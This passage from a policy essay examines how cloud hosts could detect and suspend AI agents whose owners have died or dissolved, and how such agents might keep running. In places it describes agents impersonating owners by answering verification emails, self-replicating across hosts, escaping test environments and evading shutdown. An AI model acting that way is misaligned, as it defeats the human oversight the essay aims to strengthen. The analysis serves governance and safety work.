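A host that could decide how long the wind-down takes would also have a financial reason to prolong it. If the host makes $2,000 on the firm's full $6,000 of credit, six more months of operation would earn it about $800. Storing a suspended copy at $10 a month would bring in only $60 of revenue over the same period.

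Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues for letting someone take over an ownerless agent and keep the profits. Fagan reasons that an ownerless agent that pays no tax could undercut competitors that do, and that nobody would have a reason to maintain it. If an untraceable AI runs on a large cloud provider's servers, Fagan would give it to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. If an agent is not worth capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

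This rule would quickly put useful agents back under human control. But it would also reward a host for getting past the encryption its customers bought to keep it out, and the host would have an advantage over anyone else trying to take control of an agent because the machine is in its building. The rule also fits few of the customers considered here, because Fagan reserves it for AI that nobody can trace to an owner. An agent left by a dead freelancer or a dissolved company can be traced, and the law already determines who receives their property.

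*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) instead treats the absence of an identifiable human as a reason to define a default legal status for the AI itself, because treating an AI as property or placing it under a guardian requires such a human. That status might give an injured subscriber a party to sue, but it would not improve the agent's instructions.

### Preserving the agent until someone can claim it

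Hosts could instead have the narrower job of preventing loss until a court or a rightful claimant takes over. The host would suspend the agent, save its disk and memory, and reduce the charges to the cost of storage. It would not use the customer's passwords, and it would keep a record of its actions. An heir or liquidator who proved their claim would receive everything, and the host could hand over encrypted files without reading them.

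If the agent needed active management, a court could appoint a manager. Section 4 of the 1977 Act offers a model, since it allows a judge to have disputed goods delivered to a person the court appoints. An equivalent for agents would let the appointee issue instructions, deal with subscribers and spend the remaining credit, while the host supplied access. This would need new rules. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

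Customers could also reduce the harm of a sudden stop by preparing for it. OpenAI proposed that agents always have a fallback ready, such as a script that tells the two invited guests that their meeting may not take place. The host would only have to trigger the script, so the words and decisions would remain the customer's. Hu and Fangting imagine a more elaborate arrangement for agents on blockchains, in which each owner names a human heir who would receive the agent when a registry records the owner's death. A check that the heir is human would prevent an agent from naming its own wallet as heir. An ordinary host could simply ask for a successor's contact details when a customer signs up.

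Sometimes preserving things means leaving the agent on. Suppose a dissolved firm's agent relays temperature alarms from a clinic's vaccine fridge. The host should keep it running on its existing instructions, with a spending limit, while the clinic finds a replacement or asks a court for an urgent order. A bare host would not know about the fridge unless the clinic told it, so a public notice before any non-urgent suspension would help. The host could perhaps post the notice on the agent's own website, if it is able to.

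Court supervision would be too expensive for many small agents. Hiring a lawyer to apply for an appointee could easily use up the $6,000 in the invented firm's account. If nobody applied, its agent would stay in storage, and the 40 subscribers would get neither their reports nor their money until someone took charge of what the firm left behind.

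## Can a host tell that nobody is in charge of an agent?

Before suspending an agent because nobody is in charge, a host needs to know that the workload is an agent, that its customer is gone, and that no one else has taken over. A duty to suspend would be unfair if hosts had no way to find this out. A host can often guess that a workload is an agent, but it usually needs information from outside its own systems to learn that the customer is gone. Even a host that reads every file on the machine may be unable to tell whether someone else has taken over.

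### What a host can see

According to Heim and colleagues, a compute provider has at least billing information and basic data on how a customer uses its hardware. They think this is probably enough to recognise a large training run, but a small agent is much harder to spot.

Network traffic is a bare host's best clue that a machine is running an agent. OpenClaw's timer, for instance, makes the machine contact a model company at regular intervals, day and night. The host can see the address and timing of these connections without reading the messages. But a customer-service chatbot or a script that summarises the news makes similar connections. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine makes no such connections, so the host sees only bursts of processor activity. A hosted-model service can detect agents much more reliably, because the requests it receives usually list the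 tools the model may use, such as sending email or running code.

A long gap since the last login is a weak sign that the customer is gone. Google Cloud's inactivity rules use periods of 60 and 90 days, but a living customer whose software works well may have no reason to sign in for a year. An agent that holds the account's keys can also create activity that looks like a customer's. Billing records are little better, because most declined cards have probably just expired, and a prepaid account can go many months without a failed payment. The best evidence is a death certificate, an entry in a company register or a letter from somebody who knew the customer.

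Establishing that no one has taken over the agent is even harder, because a new owner may never contact the host. If the owner supervises the agent through short replies, as MJ Rathbun's owner did, and sends them through an encrypted chat service, the host sees only a connection to that service.

| What the host examines | Is it an agent? | Is the customer gone? | Has someone else taken over? |
|---|---|---|---|
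| Billing records | Likely, if the host also sells the model calls | A failed payment is a weak sign | A new card is a hint |
| Network traffic | Regular contact with a model service is a clue | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Logins | Little evidence | A long gap is a weak sign | A login from a new place could be an heir or a thief |
| Machine usage | A weak clue | No, since an abandoned agent can stay busy | Little evidence |
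| Files and messages | Usually clear | A lack of recent human messages is a fair sign | Recent instructions reveal who has control, but not who has authority |

Even the customer's files might not show who has authority over the agent. The person sending it instructions every day may be a thief, and an heir with full authority may not have sent any yet. A will or a liquidator's appointment would show this, but neither is likely to be on the machine.

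Hosts have also made it hard for themselves to read those files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examined the policies of AWS, Microsoft and Google. All three monitor how customers use their machines, for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the details of the models customers train. All three also sell confidential computing, which keeps their own staff from accessing customers' data. In AWS's version, staff can do maintenance only through a short list of commands, none of which gives access to that data.

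### How Microsoft investigated a customer without reading its files

Microsoft ran into these limits in 2025 with a customer that was still active. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper put the number at millions of Palestinian calls a day, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

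In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said it had not accessed the military's content at any point. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, with evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, 50 days after the article appeared, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specified storage and AI subscriptions belonging to the ministry.

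Smith also credited The Guardian, saying its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft, one of the world's largest hosts, had learned from a newspaper what a government was allegedly doing on its machines. This account suits Microsoft, because it is harder to blame a host for missing something it had promised not to look at. But the review began only after the article, which supports the account.

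Business records were useful in this case partly because the customer was large. Microsoft could search its internal correspondence, knew from reporters what to look for, and could discuss its decision with the ministry. The invented firm may never have exchanged an email with one of its host's employees, so the host would have only an invoice, a payment method and some usage logs. It would have to learn what to look for from a former employee's letter, as Microsoft did from The Guardian's reporting.

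The National reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had since finished its inquiry and promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*, Microsoft will also periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones or when political circumstances change. Such a review might find a customer that had dissolved, but it is unlikely to cover a firm that sells reports to 40 subscribers.

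### Could a law make hosts look harder?

The US Constitution may limit how far a law can go in making hosts search for unsupervised agents. Lu wrote about monitoring large training runs, but much of the argument applies here too.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, so it doesn't cover a host that reads a customer's files for its own reasons. But if a statute makes the host search, a court may treat the host as the government's agent, and the search may need a warrant. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, in which courts have accepted that Facebook and Microsoft scanned for their own business reasons. Courts have also distinguished a duty to report images a company already knows about from a duty to look for them.

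On that reasoning, Congress could probably require a host to act once it knows that a customer is dead. Requiring hosts to search files for signs that a customer is alive would be riskier, because hosts don't do this now and could hardly tell a court that they had wanted to do it anyway.

Legal protection also depends on the kind of data. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this in 1979 to the numbers a person dials, but not to what they say on the call. Lu expects courts to protect encrypted files but not usage logs or purchase records. Login dates and failed payments would presumably be unprotected too.

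In 2001, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because it resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu sides with critics who answer that encryption works more like a lock, because a stranger can learn a language but cannot guess a key. Lu also cites later Supreme Court rulings on mobile phones, which gave weight to how much private data people now keep digitally.

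Customers may also have agreed to a search in their contracts. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a user of Microsoft's file storage had consented to scanning by accepting the terms of service. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had earlier held that an internet provider's contractual right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu thinks the terms of the three big hosts may not be specific enough to count as consent. This part of the argument is the easiest for a host to get around, because it could rewrite its terms to describe the search plainly.

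Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. Lu argues that ordering a host to write code that bypasses its own encryption would force it to contradict its promises to customers. Opponents reply that code that only performs a function expresses nothing. A dispute between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone might have tested this in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone by other means. The question is still open, but it would not arise if a host's duty relied only on login dates and company registers.

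Such a duty could still be challenged in court over what hosts have to report. The government can usually make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Lu expects courts to be stricter if a host has to judge whether a model might be used maliciously. A host might object to certifying that nobody is in charge of an agent, because that is also a judgement. Legislators could avoid the problem by asking only for the date of the customer's last login, which is a plain fact.

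Lu concedes that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. But reading more files to find unsupervised agents would mostly mean reading those of living customers, who vastly outnumber the missing ones.

### Why most alarms would be false

The same imbalance affects any automatic test. Suppose a host flags every account with no login for 90 days, no change in payment details and steady contact with a model service. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured how well such a test works.

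Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them ownerless, and a test that catches 90% of the ownerless accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 900 ownerless accounts and 9,990 others, so only 8.3% of the flagged accounts would be ownerless.

The host then writes to every flagged customer. If 95% of the living owners answer and no ownerless account does, about 500 false alarms remain alongside the 900 correct ones, and the share of flags that are correct rises to about 64%. To get the same result without writing to anyone, the host would have to cut the test's error rate from 1% to 0.05%.

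An agent with access to the account's mailbox can also answer the email. If half of the flagged ownerless agents reply convincingly, 450 true cases remain beside the 500 false alarms, and about 47% of the remaining flags are right. The host then misses 550 of the 1,000 ownerless accounts, 100 because the test didn't flag them and 450 because the agent replied. The agents that reply are also likely to be more capable and to have the widest access to the customer's affairs.

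All of this depends heavily on how common ownerless accounts are.

| Ownerless accounts per million | Correct flags, test alone | After an email to the customer | If half the flagged ownerless agents reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 15% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 64% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 95% | 90% |

Nobody has yet documented an agent that outlived its customer, so the top row may be closer to the truth than the bottom one. If it is, suspending every account that fails to reply would mostly affect living people.

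A second email would help less than the first, because people who miss one email often miss the next for the same reason, such as a hospital stay or an old address. If the second email also drew replies from 95% of the living owners who were left, 97% of the remaining flags would be right. If it drew replies from only half, 78% would be right. A letter or a phone call is more likely to reach someone whose email has stopped working.

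Outside reports improve the odds much more. Suppose relatives, former employees and others write to the host about 1,000 accounts, half of which are ownerless. The same test would flag 450 of them correctly and 5 wrongly, so 99% of its flags would be right before the host had emailed anyone. This is a strong argument for a duty that begins when a host receives a notice, rather than one that makes hosts scan all their accounts. But the 99% assumes honest reports. The test would do much worse if a government reported a jailed dissident's agent, because the account really would look abandoned.

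### Checks that an agent cannot answer

A host could require a verified person to confirm regularly, such as every 90 days, that they are still responsible for the agent. An emailed reply or a code sent to an online phone number would not be enough, because the agent may control both and could answer for its owner. A security key that somebody has to touch is harder for software to get past. To guard against a thief or a stranger paid by the agent, the host could also compare the person with the identity document it checked at sign-up. Video comparisons are becoming less reliable, though, as AI gets better at imitating faces.

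Only hosts would have to adopt this check, but they would need to make resellers run it on their own clients. A host that introduced it alone might lose customers to less demanding competitors.

A harder check also wrongly flags more living customers. In the invented example, suppose no agent can pass it, but only 85% of the flagged living owners complete it. The host is left with 900 true cases and about 1,500 false alarms, so about 38% of its remaining flags are right. With an email that half the agents can answer, 47% are right, but the host catches only 450 ownerless accounts instead of 900. The harder check yields a higher share of correct flags than the email only if more than 90% of the flagged living owners complete it.

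Requiring every customer to complete the check would be far worse. If 5% of the 999,000 living owners missed it, nearly 50,000 of their accounts would fail along with the 1,000 ownerless ones, so only 2% of the failed accounts would be ownerless. Even if 99.9% of living owners completed it, half of the failed accounts would still have living owners. A host would do better to ask only the customers it has already flagged, and to remind them several times.

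The check would also miss neglectful owners, because someone can touch a key four times a year without ever looking at what the agent is doing.

### Named sponsors

Organisations can also make a person responsible for each agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own account in a company's identity system and requires each account to have a sponsor, who decides whether the agent should continue. Some types of group can also be sponsors, so an agent does not have to depend on one employee.

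Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Its product overview describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager, but its instructions for administrators list the transfer as a task they can add to a workflow for departing staff. The software company Simform concludes that sponsorship transfers only if an administrator has added the task and the directory lists the sponsor's manager.

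Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* treats the transfer as automatic but warns that, without a lifecycle workflow, nobody receives an alert. The agent keeps running with the same permissions, and the manager may not know they are now responsible for it. On either reading, an agent can have a sponsor in the company's records while nobody is paying attention to it.

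Entra's expiry dates deal with this better. A company can grant an agent access to certain resources for a limited time. As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, so nobody has to prove that the sponsor has gone. The agent can also request access for itself, so the company needs a human to approve requests.

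In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) told customers they could require sponsors to review their agents regularly, but that the reviews were manual for now. It has since previewed policies for periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to the documentation. Another preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Like Google Cloud's inactivity rules, this policy removes idle agents but leaves active ones running.

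To use sponsors this way, a company has to register its agents and keep its staff directory up to date. The system works best when an employee leaves a company that still exists, and does little when the whole company disappears, because no manager is left to inherit the agent. If the invented firm's two founders had been its agent's sponsor and deputy, both would now be gone. For small customers, a host would need to name somebody outside the business, such as an accountant or a relative, and confirm that this person had agreed.

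### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier would accompany an agent's interactions, so that a website or payment company could tell that it was dealing with an agent, and which one. It could also link to information about the people and companies behind the agent.

Outside reports are a host's best source of evidence, and an identifier that named the host would help people make them. If MJ Rathbun had carried one, Scott Shambaugh could have complained to the company hosting the agent, which would have known which machine to check.

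The identifier would not show whether the owner was still alive unless it had an expiry date that only a verified person could extend. Website security certificates also expire, but software commonly renews them without human involvement. An agent could renew its own identifier in the same way unless the issuer required a person to do it.

Identifiers need wider adoption than the other remedies. Developers of agent software would have to build them in, somebody would have to issue them, and websites and payment companies would have to turn away agents without one, or owners would have little reason to use them. Anyone running open-source software such as OpenClaw could remove the identifier from their copy. That is a serious weakness against criminals, but it matters less for abandoned agents, most of which probably belonged to ordinary customers who had nothing to hide when they set them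 up. The invented firm's founders, for example, sold reports openly under the firm's name and would have had no reason to remove the identifier.

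## Does suspension by one host stop the agent?

A host with good evidence that nobody is in charge can suspend the customer's account. This stops the agent only if everything it needs to keep running is in that account. Other companies, some in other countries, may hold the rest.

### Britain's dispute over partial powers

The British government faced a national version of this problem in September 2026, when it rejected emergency shutdown powers proposed by Lord Clement-Jones. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo,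 a former OpenAI researcher, said that switching off a model in an emergency would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

About a week earlier, Clement-Jones had called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure, and had stressed that ministers would use them only as a last resort (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). Alex Sobel, the MP behind the Commons version, was also planning a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so he evidently didn't think a shutdown power would be enough.

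The two sides were partly talking about different things. The government was considering whether a dangerous model would remain available somewhere in the world, which it very likely would, while Clement-Jones had in mind a particular system about to do damage in Britain. A last resort can be worth having in that situation even if it does nothing about systems abroad.

An abandoned agent is closer to Clement-Jones's case. The invented firm's agent has its instructions, timer and subscriber list on one rented machine, so stopping that machine stops the agent, even if thousands of other customers use the same model.

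On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Countries would still have to agree on what a host must do when no human is left to control an agent.

### An agent in one account

The invented firm paid for both the agent's machine and its model calls through one hosting account. Suspending that account stops the agent's program, its timer and its access to the model, so no part of the agent is left running to restart it.

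The host should suspend the whole account, not only the machine on which it found the agent. Many customers set up their accounts to replace failed machines automatically, so if the host switches off one machine, another may start within minutes. The host may also have missed some machines, like the duplicates that the DN42 agent created each time it retried its plan. Businesses often keep a spare copy of their software in a second region in case a data centre fails, but that copy is usually in the same account, so suspending the account stops it too.

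Some of the agent's effects can continue after the host suspends it. If the firm had sold its subscriptions through automatic card payments, the payment company might keep charging 40 subscribers $120 a year each for reports that no longer arrive. Emails already queued with an outside service would still go out, and passwords or keys the agent had shared would still work. The payment company, the email service and the companies that issued the keys would each have to act, and the host can warn them only if it knows who they are.

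### Would the host's staff do it?

If somebody phoned Amazon to report that a runaway AI system was using its machines, the staff might reasonably think that the call was a hoax, or that what the customer ran was none of their business. The bills are paid, a person once signed up for the account, and running an autonomous agent is not in itself a crime. The staff would probably listen more carefully to a report that a customer was using a lot of computing power and not paying for it.

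They would have the legal right to act, at least under AWS's standard agreement. What they may lack is a motive.

Outsiders could give a host a reason to suspend the agent. A host may drop a customer to avoid bad publicity or to keep on good terms with companies that the agent is pestering. Payment companies have pushed app stores and websites into removing legal sexual material, and they could pressure a host in the same way. Government agencies that deal with networks of hijacked computers already know whom to contact at the large hosts, and a court could order a suspension if the host refused.

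But none of these people has a reason to complain about an agent like the invented firm's. A formal notice backed by a death certificate or company register entry would work better than a warning about rogue AI, because the staff could check the document without judging how dangerous the agent was.

A company register might not show that a customer is gone if the customer is a company with nobody in it. Some American legal scholars have argued that existing law would let a limited liability company continue without any human members, with software making its decisions. The register would still list such a company as active. A host could guard against this by refusing to rent to any company that cannot name a living person responsible for the account.

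### An agent spread over several companies

The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment each relied on four companies, and cutting off different services would have had very different effects.

| Company that acts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the machine | The agent's program, timers and background scripts | The email and chat accounts stay open, but the agent no longer uses them |
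| Hosted-model service | The agent's decisions, unless it can use another model | Background scripts already running on the machine |
| Email service | The agent's email | Everything else |
| Chat service | The agent's chat messages | Everything else |

The host of the machine can stop an agent of this kind without help from the other three, but the model service may not be able to. MJ Rathbun, for example, ran on a virtual machine, and whoever hosted it could have stopped the agent. The agent switched between models from several companies, so it could have carried on after losing any one of them.

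The company hosting the agent's machine is the one least likely to receive complaints. Someone who gets an abusive message from an agent can see which email or chat service carried it, and will probably report it there. The service then closes the account, but the agent keeps running.

A model service is better placed to trace the machine because each request comes from an internet address, and public registers show which company holds that address. The service can usually work out which host to warn, unless the requests pass through a reseller or another relay. A law that required hosts to act on notices could also require model services to forward credible ones.

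A shutdown order from one country has the same limits. The trade blog A-Team Insight points out that an order may reach only part of a system while the model, backups or controls are in another country. It adds that authorities who don't know how the parts fit together may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure that many other services depend on. It recommends that firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and everything those systems rely on. For an abandoned agent, somebody would have to write the inventory before the customer disappeared. Hosts could ask for a short version at sign-up, listing the model service, the payment company and any other hosts.

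The list matters most when the agent's work is split between machines at two hosts. Suppose the invented firm had used one machine to sell subscriptions and another, at a different host, to write the reports. If only the second host suspended its machine, the agent would keep taking money for reports it could no longer produce, which is worse for new subscribers than leaving both machines on. The first host would need to know about the suspension straight away.

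### An agent with copies or money elsewhere

Suspending the only running copy of an agent stops the agent, even if it has money or backups elsewhere. No software is left to spend, say, $50,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, and a backup of the agent's files does nothing until a person or another program starts it.

An agent that depends on several companies at once stops when any essential one withdraws. A second running copy makes the agent much harder to stop. If one host suspends the first copy, the second continues, and with enough money and the right credentials it might rent a replacement. Every host running a complete copy therefore has to act, possibly at about the same time, and the agent keeps running if even one refuses or never hears about the problem.

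Even copies on different hosts may all reach their model through one account at one service, which could then cut them all off by cancelling the account. This is a good reason to place a duty on hosted-model services as well as on hosts. Such a duty would not work against copies that run an open-weight model on their own machines, but running a capable model that way takes expensive hardware, so those copies would use up their money faster and have fewer hosts to choose from.

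### Tests of self-sustaining agents

Hosts will meet agents with copies elsewhere more often if agents can set up those copies themselves. RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, covers the main abilities an agent would need to do this, including getting money and computing power, and staying in operation. The best of five models scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably for long.

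In December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It had not seen a model try to copy itself without being asked, and it thought an attempt would probably fail in real conditions. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these results are better read as a minimum for what agents can do at the end of 2026. The difficulty models had passing identity checks is encouraging for anyone who wants hosts to know their customers, though newer models may no longer have it.

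ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that agents escaped from test environments, and that the escapes led to real intrusions. These incidents are more worrying than a test score, but they don't show that an agent could support itself for months, which would take a steady income and a host willing to keep it as a customer. The companies that had been running the agents were also still there to respond.

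For now, ordinary customers are a more likely source of copies. A careful business might keep a spare copy of its agent with a second host in case the first has an outage, then dissolve and leave both running. If one host suspended its copy, the other would keep working, even though the agent was not trying to escape.

### Who owns the machines

A few companies could suspend a large share of the agents whose customers are gone. Amazon and Microsoft dominate the British cloud market. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins told the Commons in June 2026 that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

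These figures measure sales, which are only a rough guide to how much computing power each company has and an even rougher guide to where abandoned agents are. A large bank spends far more on cloud services than a hobbyist, but the hobbyist is probably more likely to die without leaving anyone in charge of an agent, and may have picked a small, cheap host.

Suppose the three largest companies hosted 60% of ownerless agents, and only they would act on a notice. They could stop 60% of the agents that had a single copy. If each agent had two copies at independently chosen hosts, the chance that they could stop both would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With three copies, the chance of stopping all of them would be about 22%. An agent that was trying to stay running would be harder to stop, because it could choose hosts that ignore complaints.

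Because the three largest hosts are American, an American law requiring hosts to suspend ownerless agents could reach much further than a British one. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that the US government can already compel American companies to hand over data they hold in the UK. A law on suspending agents could presumably cover their foreign data centres too. European customers might not welcome this. ITPro reported that 74% of respondents to a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American online services, said they were worried about being cut off from services.

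Outside the large companies, hosts may fail to act for different reasons. A small host may be willing to act but have nobody reading complaints at the weekend. A clear form for notices and a phone number for urgent cases would help. A host in another country may have no legal duty to respond and may not trust a foreign company register. The intruders who attacked Thailand's finance ministry, for instance, used a rented server in Hong Kong.

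In a decentralised computing market, people rent out their own machines to strangers through shared software, often for cryptocurrency. Each owner can still switch off their own machine, but there may be no central company that knows the customer or can close an account across the whole market, and the customer's software may move to the next machine on offer. A notice would have to reach many small owners, most of whom have no staff to assess it.

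An agent on a privately owned machine has no host that could suspend it. OpenClaw runs on an ordinary home computer, and if its owner dies, the agent can continue for as long as the electricity and internet connection last. This gap may matter less than it seems, because someone eventually clears the house and unplugs the computer. Until then, only the model service can intervene, and an agent with an open-weight model doesn't need a model service.

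### Sharing warnings between hosts

Hosts could close some of these gaps by warning one another. Social media companies already use a similar system for terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. A company that finds a terrorist video adds its fingerprint, and the other members can check new uploads against it without receiving the video. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

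The members had to agree on what belonged in the database, adopt a common format and pay people to run it. The scheme still performed badly in its hardest test, in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly 300,000 were posted before it removed them. People had edited the video so that it no longer matched the known fingerprints, and Facebook eventually shared more than 800 visibly different versions with the other companies. Someone had also put a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone reported the broadcast to Facebook.

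Fingerprints would work even less well for agents, because an agent's files change whenever it updates its memory. Hosts would do better to share details that stay the same, such as the customer's company number, the account that pays for the model, or a cryptocurrency wallet address. Some of this is personal data, so hosts in Europe would need a lawful reason to share it. Companies that don't join would still leave a gap, as the file-sharing site did in 2019.

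Abandoned agents are easier to deal with than the Christchurch video in one respect, because thousands of people worked to keep the video online and possibly nobody is trying to keep an agent running. A single warning to the right host could be enough to stop one. But a mistaken warning could make a living customer lose every account they have, so each warning should include its evidence and an expiry date, and each host should check the evidence for itself.

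### Which agents a backstop would reach

The most common kind of abandoned agent is probably one that runs in a single account, since its owner usually had no reason to pay for a second copy. It is also the easiest to stop. A host that acts on a notice can stop such an agent completely, without a treaty or another company's help. The same is true of an agent that uses several companies' services but runs on one machine, provided the notice reaches that machine's host.

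When an ordinary business has left copies of an agent with two or three hosts, a backstop could work if the hosts shared notices or the copies used the same model service. An agent on a home computer will usually keep running until a relative or an executor shuts it down.

Suspension by a host would do least against an agent that runs its own model, has money and keeps copies with hosts that ignore complaints. The Cabinet Office's objection is right about such an agent, because stopping it in one place would leave it running in another, and police and governments in several countries would have to act together. Legislators would therefore be promising too much if they presented a duty on hosts as protection against escaped AI. They could make a more modest case for it as a way to switch off abandoned software, which hosts can already do on the machines they control.

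## What mistaken suspension costs, and who answers for it

A host that can stop an agent completely can also shut down a customer that is still in business. Google Cloud did this on 19 May 2026, when an automated sweep suspended the account of Railway, which sells hosting to software developers. The suspension also hit Railway's own customers. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has over three million customers, running about ten million services and databases.

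### Eight hours offline

*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's version of events. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and nine minutes later its staff found that Google had suspended the account. They filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but the machines were still off and their disks were inaccessible. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30, and the outage lasted until 06:14.

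The failure also spread beyond Google's machines. Railway ran some customers' software on AWS and on its own hardware, and those machines stayed on. But the directory for routing incoming traffic was on Google Cloud, and once saved copies of it expired, visitors saw only error messages. An agent that mostly sends requests outward might have kept working all night while ordinary websites on the same machines were unreachable.

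InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that customers could not reach their database backups because Railway's dashboard was down. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure.

The two companies' accounts of the cause are hard to reconcile. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google suspended Railway incorrectly, in an automated action that affected many accounts, and did not contact individual customers first. According to InfoQ, Google had not publicly explained the suspension. TechRadar, without naming its source, reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Perhaps Google warned other customers and missed Railway. Because a host's account carries the traffic of millions of strangers, one of Railway's customers may have triggered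 the suspension, but the incident report does not mention this.

Google Cloud says in its documentation that it notifies customers of abuse and tries not to disrupt their critical work. In this case, its systems disrupted a customer that spends at least $10 million a year with it.

Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier and is reducing Google Cloud to a backup. The incident report mentions no compensation from Google. Google was more open in May 2024, after it deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google published *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), and its cloud chief executive took the blame. UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without its backup at another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

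### One user's frozen account

A much smaller case involves OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. It rests on one person's post on Google's developer forum, *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026). The writer connected OpenClaw to Google's Gemini model through their organisation's main cloud account, tested it for about two hours and planned to delete it the next morning. By then Google had frozen the account, including every unrelated project in it.

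The freeze began on 31 March 2026 and had lasted six days when the writer posted. They describe no warning or milder first step, such as cutting off only the model. Their backups were in the same account, so they could not reach them. They paid for support, but support staff could only tell them to wait for the appeal.

The writer admits breaking Google's terms, so Google may have been right to stop the agent. The writer's complaint is that Google also stopped a marketing team's databases. Any backstop for unsupervised agents has the same problem. The agent may have other machines in the customer's account, so suspending the whole account is the surest way to stop it. That does little extra harm if the customer is dead, but it can close the business of a customer who is alive and slow to answer. A host could suspend the agent's own project first, and the rest of the account only if the agent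 reappears elsewhere in it.

Railway regained access 19 minutes after the first failure, while the OpenClaw user was still waiting on the sixth day. The comparison is loose because the suspensions had different causes, but Railway could call an account manager and the OpenClaw user had to use a form. KM (2025), commenting on a blog post about another suspension, similarly reports that Google took about a week to restore KM's account, then restricted the projects again within 24 hours without giving a specific reason. An heir or liquidator trying to recover a small account would probably face a long wait too.

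### When the risk is worth taking

Let u be the probability that nobody is in charge of an agent. Let C be the cost of stopping it wrongly, and H the harm prevented by stopping it rightly. Suspension then prevents harm worth u × H on average and imposes an average cost of (1 − u) × C. The host should suspend only if the benefit is larger, which means only if

u > C / (C + H).

If a wrongful stop costs $50,000 and a rightful one prevents $5,000 of harm, the host needs to be about 91% sure that the stop is rightful. If a rightful stop prevents $500,000 of harm, about 9% is enough.

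| Cost of a wrongful stop | Harm prevented: $5,000 | Harm prevented: $50,000 | Harm prevented: $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| $50,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| $8 million | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |

The bottom row is a rough guess at a case like Railway's, assuming that each of ten million services lost ten cents an hour for eight hours. With potential losses that large, a host that suspects one agent inside a reseller's account should ask the reseller to stop the agent, and should almost never suspend the reseller.

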